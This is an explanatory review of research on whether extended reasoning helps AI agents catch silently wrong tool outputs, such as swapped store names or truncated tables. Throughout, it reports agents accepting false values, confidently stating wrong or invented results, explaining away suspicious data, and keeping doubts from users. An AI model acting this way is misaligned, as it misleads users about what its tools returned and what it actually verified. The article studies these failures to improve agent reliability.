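# Does longer reasoning help AI agents catch silently wrong tool outputs?

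## Silent tool faults and what extended reasoning might change

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a calculator, a database, a search engine or a company's booking system. The model writes requests to tools as text. Ordinary software carries out each request and adds the reply to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before writing more. Companies use agents to answer questions about sales, process orders and edit code. In these jobs, an agent has little information beyond what its tools return.

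Tools sometimes fail with an error message and sometimes return an ordinary-looking answer that is false. Many current models write at length to themselves before they answer or act, which researchers call extended reasoning, deliberation or chain of thought. This might help them catch more of the false answers, but researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they use "catching" an error to mean several different things and study "reasoning" through several different kinds of experiment.

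### How a wrong value gets in

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark built from e-commerce workflows, write the agent's loop as three short equations. At step t the agent A has the user's query q, the history so far hₜ and a set of tools T. It picks an action aₜ, the environment E returns an observation oₜ, and the software appends both to the history:

aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T)
oₜ = E(aₜ)
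hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

An action can be a tool call, a piece of reasoning or a decision to stop. The last line appends oₜ to the history even if oₜ is wrong, and every later action depends on that history.

Suppose a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The sales table clearly shows that it was Store B, with $450,000. The agent queries the database tool, but the tool fails.

A tool might time out, in which case the agent receives an error message instead of an answer. This is a loud fault, meaning a failure that is reported to the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a tool that fails returns a result with the flag "isError: true". According to the protocol's developer documentation, *Errors*, the model reads this flagged result and can recover from it, but never sees a protocol error. A failure recorded in an engineer's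 log is therefore loud to the agent only if text reporting it also reaches the agent's context.

A silent fault is a tool result that is well formed and plausible but wrong or incomplete, with no error signal. In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), a benchmark of data-analysis agents, the tool returns "Store A, $450,000". The query ran and the format and amount are right, but the store is wrong, even though the sales table itself has not changed. Another silent fault would be a query that returned only half the rows, giving a believable total that is too low.

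The term "silent" predates current agents. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) used it for errors of this sort in a broken calculator and in an object detector that mistook a tomato for an apple. In the paper, an error needs catching only when d(o, o*), the distance between what the tool returned and what it should have returned, exceeds a threshold ε beyond which the agent does worse at its task. If the query had returned Store B with $449,999, the error would not have mattered to a user who wanted to know the top store.

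*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. It divides failures into signalled and unsignalled, according to whether the tool's response indicates that the call failed. The unsignalled class includes a bank balance returned as "#Zx!!" with a status of "ok", which nobody would mistake for a real balance. The wrong store is harder to catch because nothing about the value looks odd.

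How suspicious a value looks depends on what the agent can compare it with. The product of 120 and 131 must end in zero, so a calculator result ending in 7 is clearly wrong. A fuel reading above the tank's capacity is suspicious to any agent that has seen the capacity. But $450,000 is a plausible revenue figure and Store A is a real store, so the agent can't detect the swap without evidence that ties the amount to its store. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their benchmark because an agent needs earlier or dated evidence to recognise that a value is stale, and their agents had none.

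### From noticing to disclosure

Suppose instead that the agent printed a few rows of the sales table earlier in the session, and one showed Store B with $450,000. The query now returns Store A with the same amount, so the agent's context contains a row that conflicts with the result.

The agent may or may not notice the fault, that is, treat the result as a possible problem. If it does, it may check by obtaining fresh evidence, either by running the query again or by reading the full set of rows. It may also notice the fault and not check. For example, a model can write that the two figures look inconsistent, add that the query is probably more up to date than the printed rows, and continue with Store A. This is rationalization, which means explaining away a suspicious value instead of testing it.

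Checking can go wrong too. An agent that confirms the revenue is positive and of a reasonable size hasn't checked which store it belongs to. An agent that reruns the query may go through the same faulty label lookup and get Store A again. An agent that reads the rows will find that the amount belongs to Store B, but it must then drop its earlier answer, which is still in its context. Tao and Yin separately count answers that adopt the wrong value without any check and answers that adopt it even though the agent made a relevant check after seeing it. The user receives "Store A" either way, but a prompt that asks for more checks could help only with the first kind of failure.

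Disclosure comes last and means telling the user that a tool result was doubtful, missing or overridden. An agent can correct the answer to Store B without mentioning that the query returned the wrong store. That helps the user now, but the error will return when a colleague runs the same query without an agent to correct it. An agent can also disclose the doubt but still pass on the error, by answering "Store A" and adding that the figures may be unreliable.

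An agent can skip earlier stages and still reach later ones. For example, an agent that runs every query twice out of habit may end up using Store B without ever having suspected Store A. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent noticed the fault, and a wrong answer doesn't show which stage failed.

Researchers also define noticing differently. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, has a judge model read what the agent wrote immediately after the tool result, so an agent that suspected something but wrote nothing counts as not noticing. Zhang and colleagues require the agent to identify an anomaly and take some related remedial action. Tao and Yin check for an explicit mention in the final response. An agent that remarks in passing that Store A is surprising, then answers "Store A" without comment, counts as noticing only by Kraishan's measure.

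### Where the thinking happens

A model can examine a tool result in its reasoning only if it reasons after receiving the result, and in many systems it does not. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude (*Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*) describes two arrangements. In one, the model thinks once at the start of its turn, calls a tool, reads the result and continues without thinking again. In the other, called interleaved thinking, it can think again after each result, before its next step.

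The difference is large in the store example. A model that thinks only once will think about how to write the query. Its thinking is over by the time "Store A" arrives, so it can scrutinize the result only in the visible reply. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 does not support interleaved thinking. Turning on its thinking therefore adds deliberation at the start of each turn but none between a tool result and the next action in that turn.

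It is also hard to check a model's thoughts for signs of doubt because, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company never returns the raw text. Any readable thinking it does return is a summary written by a different model, and that summary might omit a passing suspicion about Store A.

### Four comparisons that pass under one name

Some experiments change only the prompt, so that the model either writes out its reasoning before each action or must act directly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind on tasks with deliberately injected tool faults. The model's trained weights are the same in both conditions, so any difference must come from the prompt and the text it elicits. A difference is good evidence that writing out reasoning matters for that model on that task, but weaker evidence about why, because an instruction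 to reason can also hint that something needs care. Sun and colleagues guarded against this by separately varying a request for step-by-step reasoning and a warning that the tool can give incorrect answers, since a model could benefit from the warning with very little deliberation.

Other experimenters switch thinking on and off in a single model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes building such a switch by taking a model that already thinks and training it further on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples. The developer marks each kind with a flag and leaves the thinking block empty in the non-thinking examples. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two modes share the same weights and differ only in the prompt. Of the four comparisons, this one comes closest to isolating deliberation, provided the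 model does its thinking after it receives the tool result.

Its weakness is that a model with thinking off can still reason in its visible answer. Zhu and colleagues describe the empty block as hiding the ability to reason rather than removing it, and *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) argues that such models only partly suppress reasoning. If an experiment finds no difference between the modes, that may be because the model was reasoning in both.

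The on/off switch for thinking is also disappearing from some of the strongest models. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among those that reject the "off" setting. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026), a study of how models read defective grading schemes, had to limit its test of deliberation to models whose thinking can be turned on and off, which excluded Opus 5.5. Clean comparisons of the two settings will therefore tend to come from models smaller or older than frontier models.

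The matched pair is a looser comparison. Here the researcher compares a reasoning model, which its developer trained to deliberate at length (usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs), with an instruct model, a standard chat model from the same family without that training. This can help a buyer decide which of the two to put in charge of a sales database. It cannot show that deliberation caused the difference, because the models have different weights and may also differ in their training data or in how reliably they format a tool call. Studies sometimes mix designs under one heading. Kraishan compares three pairs, but the Claude pair is a single model, Haiku 4.5, with thinking on and off. A researcher could isolate the effect of training by holding the starting model fixed and training it to reason, though this would leave open how much of the effect comes from the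 thoughts the model writes on a given task.

Finally, one can raise the thinking budget and test whether the agent catches more errors. But Anthropic describes its budget as a target, and the model may stop well short of it, so two budgets can produce nearly the same thinking. Anthropic's newer models replace the budget with an "effort" setting, which affects the whole response and not just the thinking. If an agent on high effort reads the sales table twice, it may catch an error because of the second reading rather than longer reasoning.

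Researchers can control the length of reasoning more tightly by truncating it. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about images and other media, has the model write one thought of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and then cuts it off at fixed points. This sets how much thinking precedes the answer, but it tests thoughts that stop partway through. A budget of zero is also not always the same as turning thinking off, because for some models the thinking prompt differs even when the thought is empty. Letting the model choose its own length and then comparing long thoughts with short ones would be misleading. Harder cases lead to longer thoughts, so length would correlate with failure even if it did no harm.

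### Accepting a wrong result and inventing one

In the cases so far, a tool gave the agent a bad result. Critics of reasoning models also report a different failure, in which the agent makes up a result that no tool returned. The literature often uses the same word for both failures.

Sethi and colleagues use the corrupted bank balance to illustrate how an agent can respond. It can report honestly that the account service returned an unreadable value, refuse by claiming that it has no access to balances even though the tool exists to provide them, or pass on "#Zx!!" with a warning. The remaining response, which they call fabrication, covers two quite different acts: inventing a balance of $4,182.30 and stating without comment that the balance is "#Zx!!". Kaynar and colleagues define fabrication more broadly, as asserting any wrong or unsupported value, including a total correctly computed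 from a table that the tool had cut in half.

In a stricter usage, fabrication means reporting a tool call or result that never occurred. By that definition, the agent that answers "Store A" has not fabricated anything, but it has adopted a wrong value, meaning that its final answer rests on one. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, has cases on both sides of this distinction. In one, models rely too heavily on a tool's verdict about heart-rate and location data. In another, the experimenters remove the tool that verifies whether relief supplies are available, and a model produces a result without calling any tool.

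Because of this distinction, a program that searches the tool log for every figure in the answer will catch $4,182.30 but miss "Store A, $450,000", since that line is in the log. The distinction also affects which findings contradict each other. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) concerns tool hallucination, which is a form of invention. Its findings about reasoning models could be right even if those models are better than their non-reasoning counterparts at noticing that a tool returned the wrong store.

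There are four views on how reasoning affects an agent's response to silent tool faults. The first is that it helps catch errors, because a model that writes about a result before building on it has a chance to notice that the result does not fit. The second is that reasoning models change their plans more readily after a fault but are no more likely to question the value. The third is that deliberation makes a model more likely to keep the bad value, because it has room to construct a reason why Store A must be right after all. The fourth is that training models to reason makes them more likely to invent tool calls and results.

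## The case that deliberation catches wrong values

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) describes an agent, Claude Sonnet 5, catching a silent fault. Sonnet had to evaluate 2x² − 2 at x = 3, and its tool returned 88/5. Sonnet worked through the arithmetic in writing, got 16, and noted that the tool's result appeared to be wrong. It then repeated the call and received 16.

People who expect deliberation to catch errors think it works roughly as follows. The model first needs an expectation about the answer, which can be loose. In another run, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a tool to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and received only the root 8. It noted that a quadratic typically has two solutions, factored the expression and found the missing root, 3. A loose expectation won't expose every error, so the model may have to recompute the value and compare the two results. If they differ,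 it must decide which is wrong. Sun and colleagues call this fault assignment and treat it as a separate problem from detection, because the error could lie in the tool, the model's request or the context it was working from. The model's recalculation could also be wrong.

An agent that goes straight from a tool result to its next action may still detect that something is wrong, but it has no figure of its own in its context to compare with 88/5.

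Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested this on 31 maths problems, secretly replacing at most one tool result per trial with a plausible wrong one. When nothing required the agent to check its work, Haiku solved 21 of 29 corrupted problems (72.4%) and Sonnet solved 22 of 27 (81.5%). When a prompt made the agent reconsider its reasoning and tool use before its answer counted, both models solved every corrupted problem. With this prompt, each model wrongly flagged a tool output only once on the 31 problems with no corruption.

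These conditions were close to ideal, because the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool and the fault never recurred within a trial. In 50 of the 55 corrupted trials with the extra prompt, the agent called a tool again after receiving the bad value, and in 11 of those it repeated the same call and got the true result. The perfect scores therefore reflect both thinking and fresh evidence.

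### When a disagreement points to the tool

Fault assignment is hard because models make mistakes too, often more of them than the tool does. Let t be the probability that the tool returns a wrong value and m the probability that the model's own calculation is wrong. Assume that the two err independently and that, if both are wrong, they arrive at different wrong values. A wrong tool then always produces a disagreement, and a correct tool produces one only when the model has slipped:

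P(tool wrong | disagreement) = t / (t + m(1 − t))

If a tool errs 1% of the time and a model errs 10% of the time, then in 10,000 calls the tool is wrong 100 times. In the other 9,900, the model gets the sum wrong 990 times. That makes 1,090 disagreements, and the tool is wrong in only about 9% of them. A model in this position should usually trust the tool's output over its own answer.

If the model's error rate falls to 1%, the number of false alarms drops from 990 to 99, and the tool is wrong in about 50% of disagreements. If the model's error rate falls to 0.1%, the tool is wrong in about 91% of them. The tool is equally reliable in all three cases. So careful reasoning can help by making the model more likely to compare the values and by making a mismatch better evidence that the tool is wrong.

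Real models fall towards the bad end of this range. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on arithmetic problems without a tool. The larger instruct model got 68.8% right, and its thinking version got 91.1%. Those scores imply that if a tool errs 1% of the time, a disagreement with it signals a tool error about 3% of the time for the instruct model and 10% for the thinking model. That is a threefold improvement, but a thinking model that overrode the tool at every mismatch would still reject a correct result nine times in ten.

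The formula treats every disagreement alike, although a negative sales total is much stronger evidence of a fault than a total that is off by one digit. Its independence assumption fails if the model misreads the question and carries the misreading into both its tool call and its own calculation. The two values would then agree, and the error would go unnoticed. The formula also doesn't apply to the store example, where the model can't calculate which store sold the most and has to look it up.

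A fault-injection experiment can make a model that readily distrusts its tools look better than it is. If half of a tool's outputs are wrong, a model with a 10% error rate is right to blame the tool in about 91% of disagreements. The same habit would do harm with a tool that almost always works, because the model would reject correct outputs.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found that reasoning models that write and run code while solving maths problems sometimes discard correct results. Nobody had tampered with the code executor. The researchers had a language model audit more than 32,000 cases. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the reasoning model kept its own result. One problem was to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of a parabola. The model reasoned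 that it was 18 and gave that answer, even though the code had returned the correct value, 17. Discarded correct results accounted for at least 15% of the errors for every model on every dataset.

### Early tests with a broken calculator

Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2024 in models with no trained deliberation phase. They generated 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7) and showed each model a false calculator output, with a digit changed, the magnitude shifted or the sign flipped. When the task was to give the answer, asking the models to reason step by step helped all five. GPT-3.5 rose from 23% to 46% and GPT-4 from 76% to 86%. Adding a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5 further, to 81%. In the terms used above, reasoning lowers m, and the warning raises the model's estimate of t.

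The researchers then changed the task. They added 300 correct outputs and asked each model only to accept or reject what the calculator had returned, so a model could now lose marks by being too suspicious. These are the results without any warning, beside each model's accuracy when it solved the equations step by step with no tool:

| Model | Own answers correct, step by step | Verdicts correct, no chain of thought | Verdicts correct, with chain of thought |
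|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.7% | 79% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 92% | 96% |
| Command-R | 52.3% | 62% | 59% |
| Command-R+ | 75.7% | 83% | 73% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 92% | 95% |

Chain of thought helped the two models that were best at arithmetic and hurt the other three. Most errors with chain of thought were false rejections. The model miscopied a term of the equation into its reasoning, solved the wrong equation and rejected the calculator's correct answer.

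Weak arithmetic explains only part of the loss. Under the earlier assumptions, a model that rejected every output differing from its own answer would score 1 − m/2 on this balanced test, since it would err only when the output was correct and its own answer was wrong. That score is about 95% for GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5, very close to their actual scores, but 90% for GPT-3.5, which scored 70%. Sun and colleagues speculate that solving an equation and judging the tool at the same time overburdens a model, and suggest using separate calls for the two tasks.

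### Removing the chain of thought

A calculator test has only one tool and one step. For longer tasks, the best evidence that written reasoning helps comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who ran the same agents on the same faults with and without it.

Their agents work in a temporary directory of real files with real access permissions. They have eight tools, which also let them query databases, call a local web server, run a restricted set of shell commands and do arithmetic. There are 30 tasks (10 easy, 12 medium and 8 hard), and the minimum number of tool calls per task ranges from two to seven. Each task has a known correct answer and is designed with a second way to reach it, so that a single broken tool never makes the task impossible.

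The fault occurs on the first call that matches a target specified in the task. Of the nine fault types, three are temporary (timeouts, network errors and locked databases), and a retry has a 50% chance of succeeding. The other six persist however often the agent retries. Most of the nine types are obvious failures. The clearest silent one is called "partial success", in which the call appears to work but returns a truncated, plausible result.

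The four agents were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, of which only DeepSeek-V4 is a reasoning model. Each attempted every compatible pairing of task and fault three times, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. A judge model compared each final answer with the truth and classed the run as correct, an honest failure or "fabricated". In an honest failure, the agent reported the data as unavailable, stated no result or produced no answer. The researchers counted all other runs as "fabricated", but "confident wrong answer" is a better name because the agent invented nothing in many of these runs. Two judge models agreed on 94% of the runs that both graded.

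DeepSeek-V4 did best, with 67.6% of runs correct and 5.5% ending in a confident wrong answer. Haiku was correct almost as often (62.9%) but gave a confident wrong answer in 19.0% of runs, more than three times DeepSeek-V4's rate. The larger Llama model was correct in 33.0% of runs and confidently wrong in 18.7%. The smaller one was correct in 18.9% and confidently wrong in 25.9%.

The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model:

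| Fault | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Authentication required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exited with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
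| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Permission errors were the hardest to get around, but agents mostly said they had failed. Truncated data was easier to recover from but far more likely to lead to a false report. In one run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000. The true total was $48,750.

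Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts the faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and builds its answer on it. The retry counts don't support the alternative explanation that agents make things up after repeated failures. Where a persistent fault was visible, agents that retried the call three or more times gave confident wrong answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. With truncated or malformed data, 91% of agents repeated the call at most once.

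An agent may notice a problem and still not repeat the call, but a further experiment supports the researchers' reading. They kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

They then reran the main experiment without chain of thought, so agents issued actions directly. Confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, with increases for every model and every fault. The rate rose from 38% to 52% on truncated data and from 16% to 28% on malformed output. The share of correct answers was almost unchanged, at 45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without.

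Since the three outcomes add up to 100%, honest failures must have fallen from 37.1% to about 28.9%. So over 2,100 runs, the net effect of deliberation was to replace some 170 confident wrong answers with about as many honest failures, and it produced almost no additional right answers. For the person who wanted the revenue total, "the data looks incomplete" is much better than $32,000, but they still don't have the correct total of $48,750. Thinking about a truncated table can't restore the missing rows. The agent has to find them by the other route, and on balance the agents that reasoned did not do this more successfully.

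Runs that produced no answer count as "honest" failures, so some of the shift may come from agents that stopped or ran out of steps without admitting anything. The figures are also net totals, so some runs could have moved from wrong to right while others moved from right to failed.

Written reasoning seems to do more than make agents cautious about what they assert. Kaynar and colleagues kept the chain of thought and added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. This cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with the clearest gains on faults that came with an error message. It didn't help on truncated data, where the rate was 38% before and 40% after, because an agent that believes it has all the rows has no reason to think the instruction applies. Written reasoning did help on truncated data, which suggests that it sometimes led agents to notice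 that rows were missing.

### Substituted values, and a reasoning model that still fails

A truncated result can leave traces that an agent could find by reading slowly, such as a list of monthly sales that stops in June, but a swapped value such as "Store A, $450,000" leaves none. A sceptic could therefore accept everything in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment and still doubt that deliberation catches swapped values.

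The experiment can't settle this, partly because its truncation fault didn't have the same effect in every run. In 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, it changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only one row. The researchers also list web replies "with no numbers to rescale" among the outputs the fault couldn't degrade, which implies that it altered the numbers in some other replies. They don't report the runs with altered numbers separately.

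Yang and colleagues tested substitution directly with a code task in which the agent has to run a program to evaluate a single arithmetic expression. They scaled every number the program printed up or down by a factor of at most two, and in half of the problems they also flipped the sign. Rerunning the program produced the same distortion, so a second call did not help by itself. The larger Qwen3 instruct model adopted the false number in 37.9% of runs, and the thinking version did so in 19.2%. For the smaller pair, the rate was 52.2% for the instruct model and 39.4% for the thinking model.

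The results by operation mostly fit the idea that the model recomputes the value. In the larger pair, adoption fell from 11.3% to zero on addition, from 37.3% to 6.0% on division and from 47.3% to 15.3% on multiplication. On exponentiation, where the problems raise one decimal number to the power of another, it fell only from 48.7% to 45.3%. Remainders are an exception. They are much easier to work out than decimal powers, yet adoption hardly changed (20.0% to 19.3%).

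A second test used web search. The experimenters rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. With thinking, adoption of the wrong answer fell from 75.7% to 57.7% in the larger pair of models and from 81.9% to 63.1% in the smaller pair. The thinking models probably gave more weight to what they already knew when the search results contradicted it. Recomputation can't explain the drop, and better knowledge can't explain much of it, because without a tool the thinking models answered only two or three percentage points more of these questions correctly.

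This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond truncated data, with some qualifications. The comparison is between matched thinking and instruct models, so the difference could come from their training rather than from the thinking done on each problem. When the experimenters made the numerical errors much larger, the smaller thinking model adopted them slightly more often than its instruct sibling (30.9% against 26.8%), though this gap could be due to chance. Recomputing the value also did not always prevent a wrong answer. In the code runs where the thinking models adopted a false number, their final reasoning contained the correct one 64% of the time for the larger model and 73% for the smaller.

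DeepSeek-V4's results raise a different difficulty for this view. It had the lowest rate of confident wrong answers in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, but on truncated data that rate was 27.2%, about five times its overall figure. In the experiment that varied only the tool's reply, it gave a confident wrong answer in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with an explicit denial. Its low overall rate therefore owes a lot to how well it handled faults it was told about, and understates the risk with incomplete data. Still, 27.2% is below the four-agent average of 38.3%, and the experiment included no instruct version of DeepSeek-V4 to show what reasoning training contributed.

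Other comparisons don't show even a partial benefit. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which measures how well agents cope with noisy conditions, reports lower robustness scores for thinking models than for non-thinking models in most scenarios. In Kraishan's three model pairs, the reasoning models detected tool faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their instruct counterparts.

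## The case that deliberation adds action but not checking

When a tool returns a bad value, a reasoning model might try another query or another tool without checking whether the first value was right. It would look more adaptive than an instruct model but be no better at catching false values. The main evidence for this view comes from Kraishan, whose reasoning models detected fewer faults and changed course more often.

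### One broken call in a working system

Kraishan took 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark that uses ordinary Python programs to simulate services such as a file system, a trading account, travel booking and a vehicle's controls. In each task, a user makes a series of requests (a median of five), and the agent calls tools for each request until it is ready to reply.

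A layer of code between the agent and the tools broke one call per trial. Three of the four possible faults were loud: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a call that the tool rejected as if a parameter had been renamed. In the fourth, silent fault, the call succeeded, but the code altered the returned value while keeping its type and shape. It changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The underlying data stayed correct and the fault never recurred, so an agent that repeated the call would normally get the true value.

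Six models attempted every task twice under each fault and twice with no fault, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested a change to the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

The judge model assessed noticing without being told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched Kraishan's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded. Coding "explained the anomaly away" as a separate category was too unreliable to use.

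Agents noticed 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call in question had succeeded, so some of their reports in the silent-fault trials probably weren't prompted by the fault. Detection rates for the three loud faults were within half a percentage point of each other, even though each fault calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result.

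Timeouts and silent faults both occurred at a median of the second step, so timing doesn't explain the gap. But this early timing did make silent faults harder to catch, because an agent on its second step has seen few earlier results and often has nothing to compare a false value with.

### Reasoning models and their siblings

The six models formed three matched pairs, and Kraishan compared trials with the same task, fault and repetition. In this table, the reasoning model's rate comes first in each pair, with the difference in percentage points in brackets:

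| Pair | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on and off | 82.0% vs 88.2% (−6.2) | 75.2% vs 70.8% (+4.3) | 66.5% vs 68.3% (−1.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 78.6% vs 82.5% (−4.0) | 74.6% vs 65.9% (+8.7) | 38.9% vs 42.1% (−3.2) |
| Qwen3 thinking and instruct | 67.5% vs 84.0% (−16.6) | 92.6% vs 74.8% (+17.8) | 44.2% vs 46.6% (−2.5) |
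| All 450 matched pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The pooled differences in noticing and in changing the next action are statistically significant. Qwen3 accounts for much of both and is the only model family in which both are significant on their own. Claude's shortfall in noticing is significant in the matched trials but not across all its faulted trials. The pooled difference in recovery could easily be due to chance (95% interval −9.3 to +4.5 points).

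Recovery here has a narrow meaning. Kraishan compared the state of the simulated services at the end of a trial, Sₐ, with their state after the same model had done the same task without a fault, S_c:

A(Sₐ, S_c) = (fields of S_c that have the same value in Sₐ) / (all fields of S_c)

A trial counts as recovered only if A = 1. This standard is noisy, because two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a silent fault, the rate was 60.4%. The small difference doesn't show that silent faults are nearly harmless, because an agent can read a false account balance and repeat it to the user without changing the account, and the trial can still count as recovered.

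In Kraishan's interpretation, deliberation helps a model generate another action more than it helps the model check whether a returned value fits what the task implies. If this is right, a company that chooses a reasoning model because it expects more caution may be disappointed.

Studies of how reasoning models review their own answers offer some support. *First Try Matters* (2025) split long chains of thought into successive candidate answers and found that more than 90% of later reflections left the answer unchanged, while usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The 90% figure includes reflections that confirmed an already correct answer, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examines failures more directly. DeepSeek-R1 often checked its work after giving a first answer, but this corrected only five failed answers,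 all by fixing the format. In many of that study's reasoning traces, the model starts over without identifying why the previous attempt failed, which is close to what Kraishan describes. But these models were reviewing their own work, and a model may treat a value from a tool differently.

### What the matched pairs leave open

The −9.3-point figure combines loud and silent faults, and Kraishan doesn't report them separately. Silent faults made up 374 of the 1,310 faulted trials, or 29%. If the matched pairs have the same mix, the whole difference could come from loud faults alone, with a 13-point gap, or from silent faults alone, with a gap of about 33 points. Kraishan's statistical model adjusts for the type of fault, but this doesn't show which type produces the gap. The headline result therefore can't establish that reasoning models are worse at catching silently wrong values.

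The test of deliberation was also weak. The reasoning models had a thinking budget of only 2,048 tokens. Haiku 4.5 can't think between a tool result and its next action, so the Claude pair mostly tests the effect of thinking before the bad value arrives. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a tool call as plain text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and those calls never ran.

A more basic problem is that Kraishan's measure misses suspicions that an agent doesn't state. This could undercount suspicion in reasoning models especially, because they can consider a doubt privately and then make the next call without mentioning it. Yang and colleagues often found private doubt in the Qwen3 family, which contributes most to Kraishan's result. In the code runs where the two thinking models adopted a false number, they mentioned a conflict in their final reasoning 88% and 96% of the time, but agents in that study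 rarely warned the user.

Changed actions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Kraishan counts a change whenever the agent's first action after the fault uses a different tool or different arguments from the affected call. If a query silently returns the wrong account balance, this measure counts an agent that suspects nothing and moves on to the next step, as well as one that distrusts the balance without saying so and looks it up another way. It does not count an agent that repeats the identical query, which is the simplest effective check in this experiment. The extra 10.4 points could therefore include unspoken checks as well as actions by agents that suspected nothing. Yang and colleagues found that nearly every model made more calls when the code tool's output was false, which suggests that agents sometimes act on suspicion without writing it down.

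Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). Within each type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed it, but this association weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also controlled for differences between models.

### Asking for a check

Agents that don't test values unprompted can be told to, but the instruction did not significantly increase noticing in Kraishan's test. Kraishan added a line to the prompt for Haiku, both with and without thinking, asking it to check briefly after every tool call that the result was what it expected. Noticing rose by 0.6 points without thinking and 2.5 points with it. On silent faults, it fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

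This contrasts with the broken-calculator tests, in which a short warning greatly improved GPT-3.5's answers. Kraishan suggests that judging a single output on request is easier for a model than spotting an anomaly while carrying out a plan. Also, unlike Kraishan's line, the calculator warning gave the model a reason to doubt the tool by stating that it could be wrong.

The null result covers one instruction and one model. Yang and colleagues gave six models a more specific prompt, which told them to verify conflicting results through further tool use. Average adoption of false values fell from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code tool and from 75.4% to 70.0% with web search, while accuracy when the tools returned correct results barely changed. A prompt can therefore help, but most of the problem remained.

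### Impossible statistics, with thinking on and off

It is unclear whether the models in Kraishan's experiment had a chance to think about the false value. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models that chance by putting all the evidence in the prompt, before any reasoning. Their experiment used no tools, so it can test whether thinking improves checking but not whether it adds action.

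The model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, and it must give a single estimate. In one scenario, the number is the share of customers a company retains. An analyst describes a study of 2,400 accounts and estimates 75%, while a senior colleague, a bank and a customer put the figure between 45% and 48%. The other scenarios are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

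The experimenters varied the analyst's claim. In the valid version, the analyst reports a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. In the impossible version, the method is the same but the interval is 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is about √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should be more than 3 points wide, not 0.06. A model can discover the error by reasoning alone.

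Pradhan and Goley measured trust with a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other figures. If a is 75% and the other figures are 45%, 48% and 45%, then c is 46%. A model that answers 46% scores 0, one that answers 75% scores 1, and one that answers 70% scores (70 − 46) / (75 − 46), or about 0.83.

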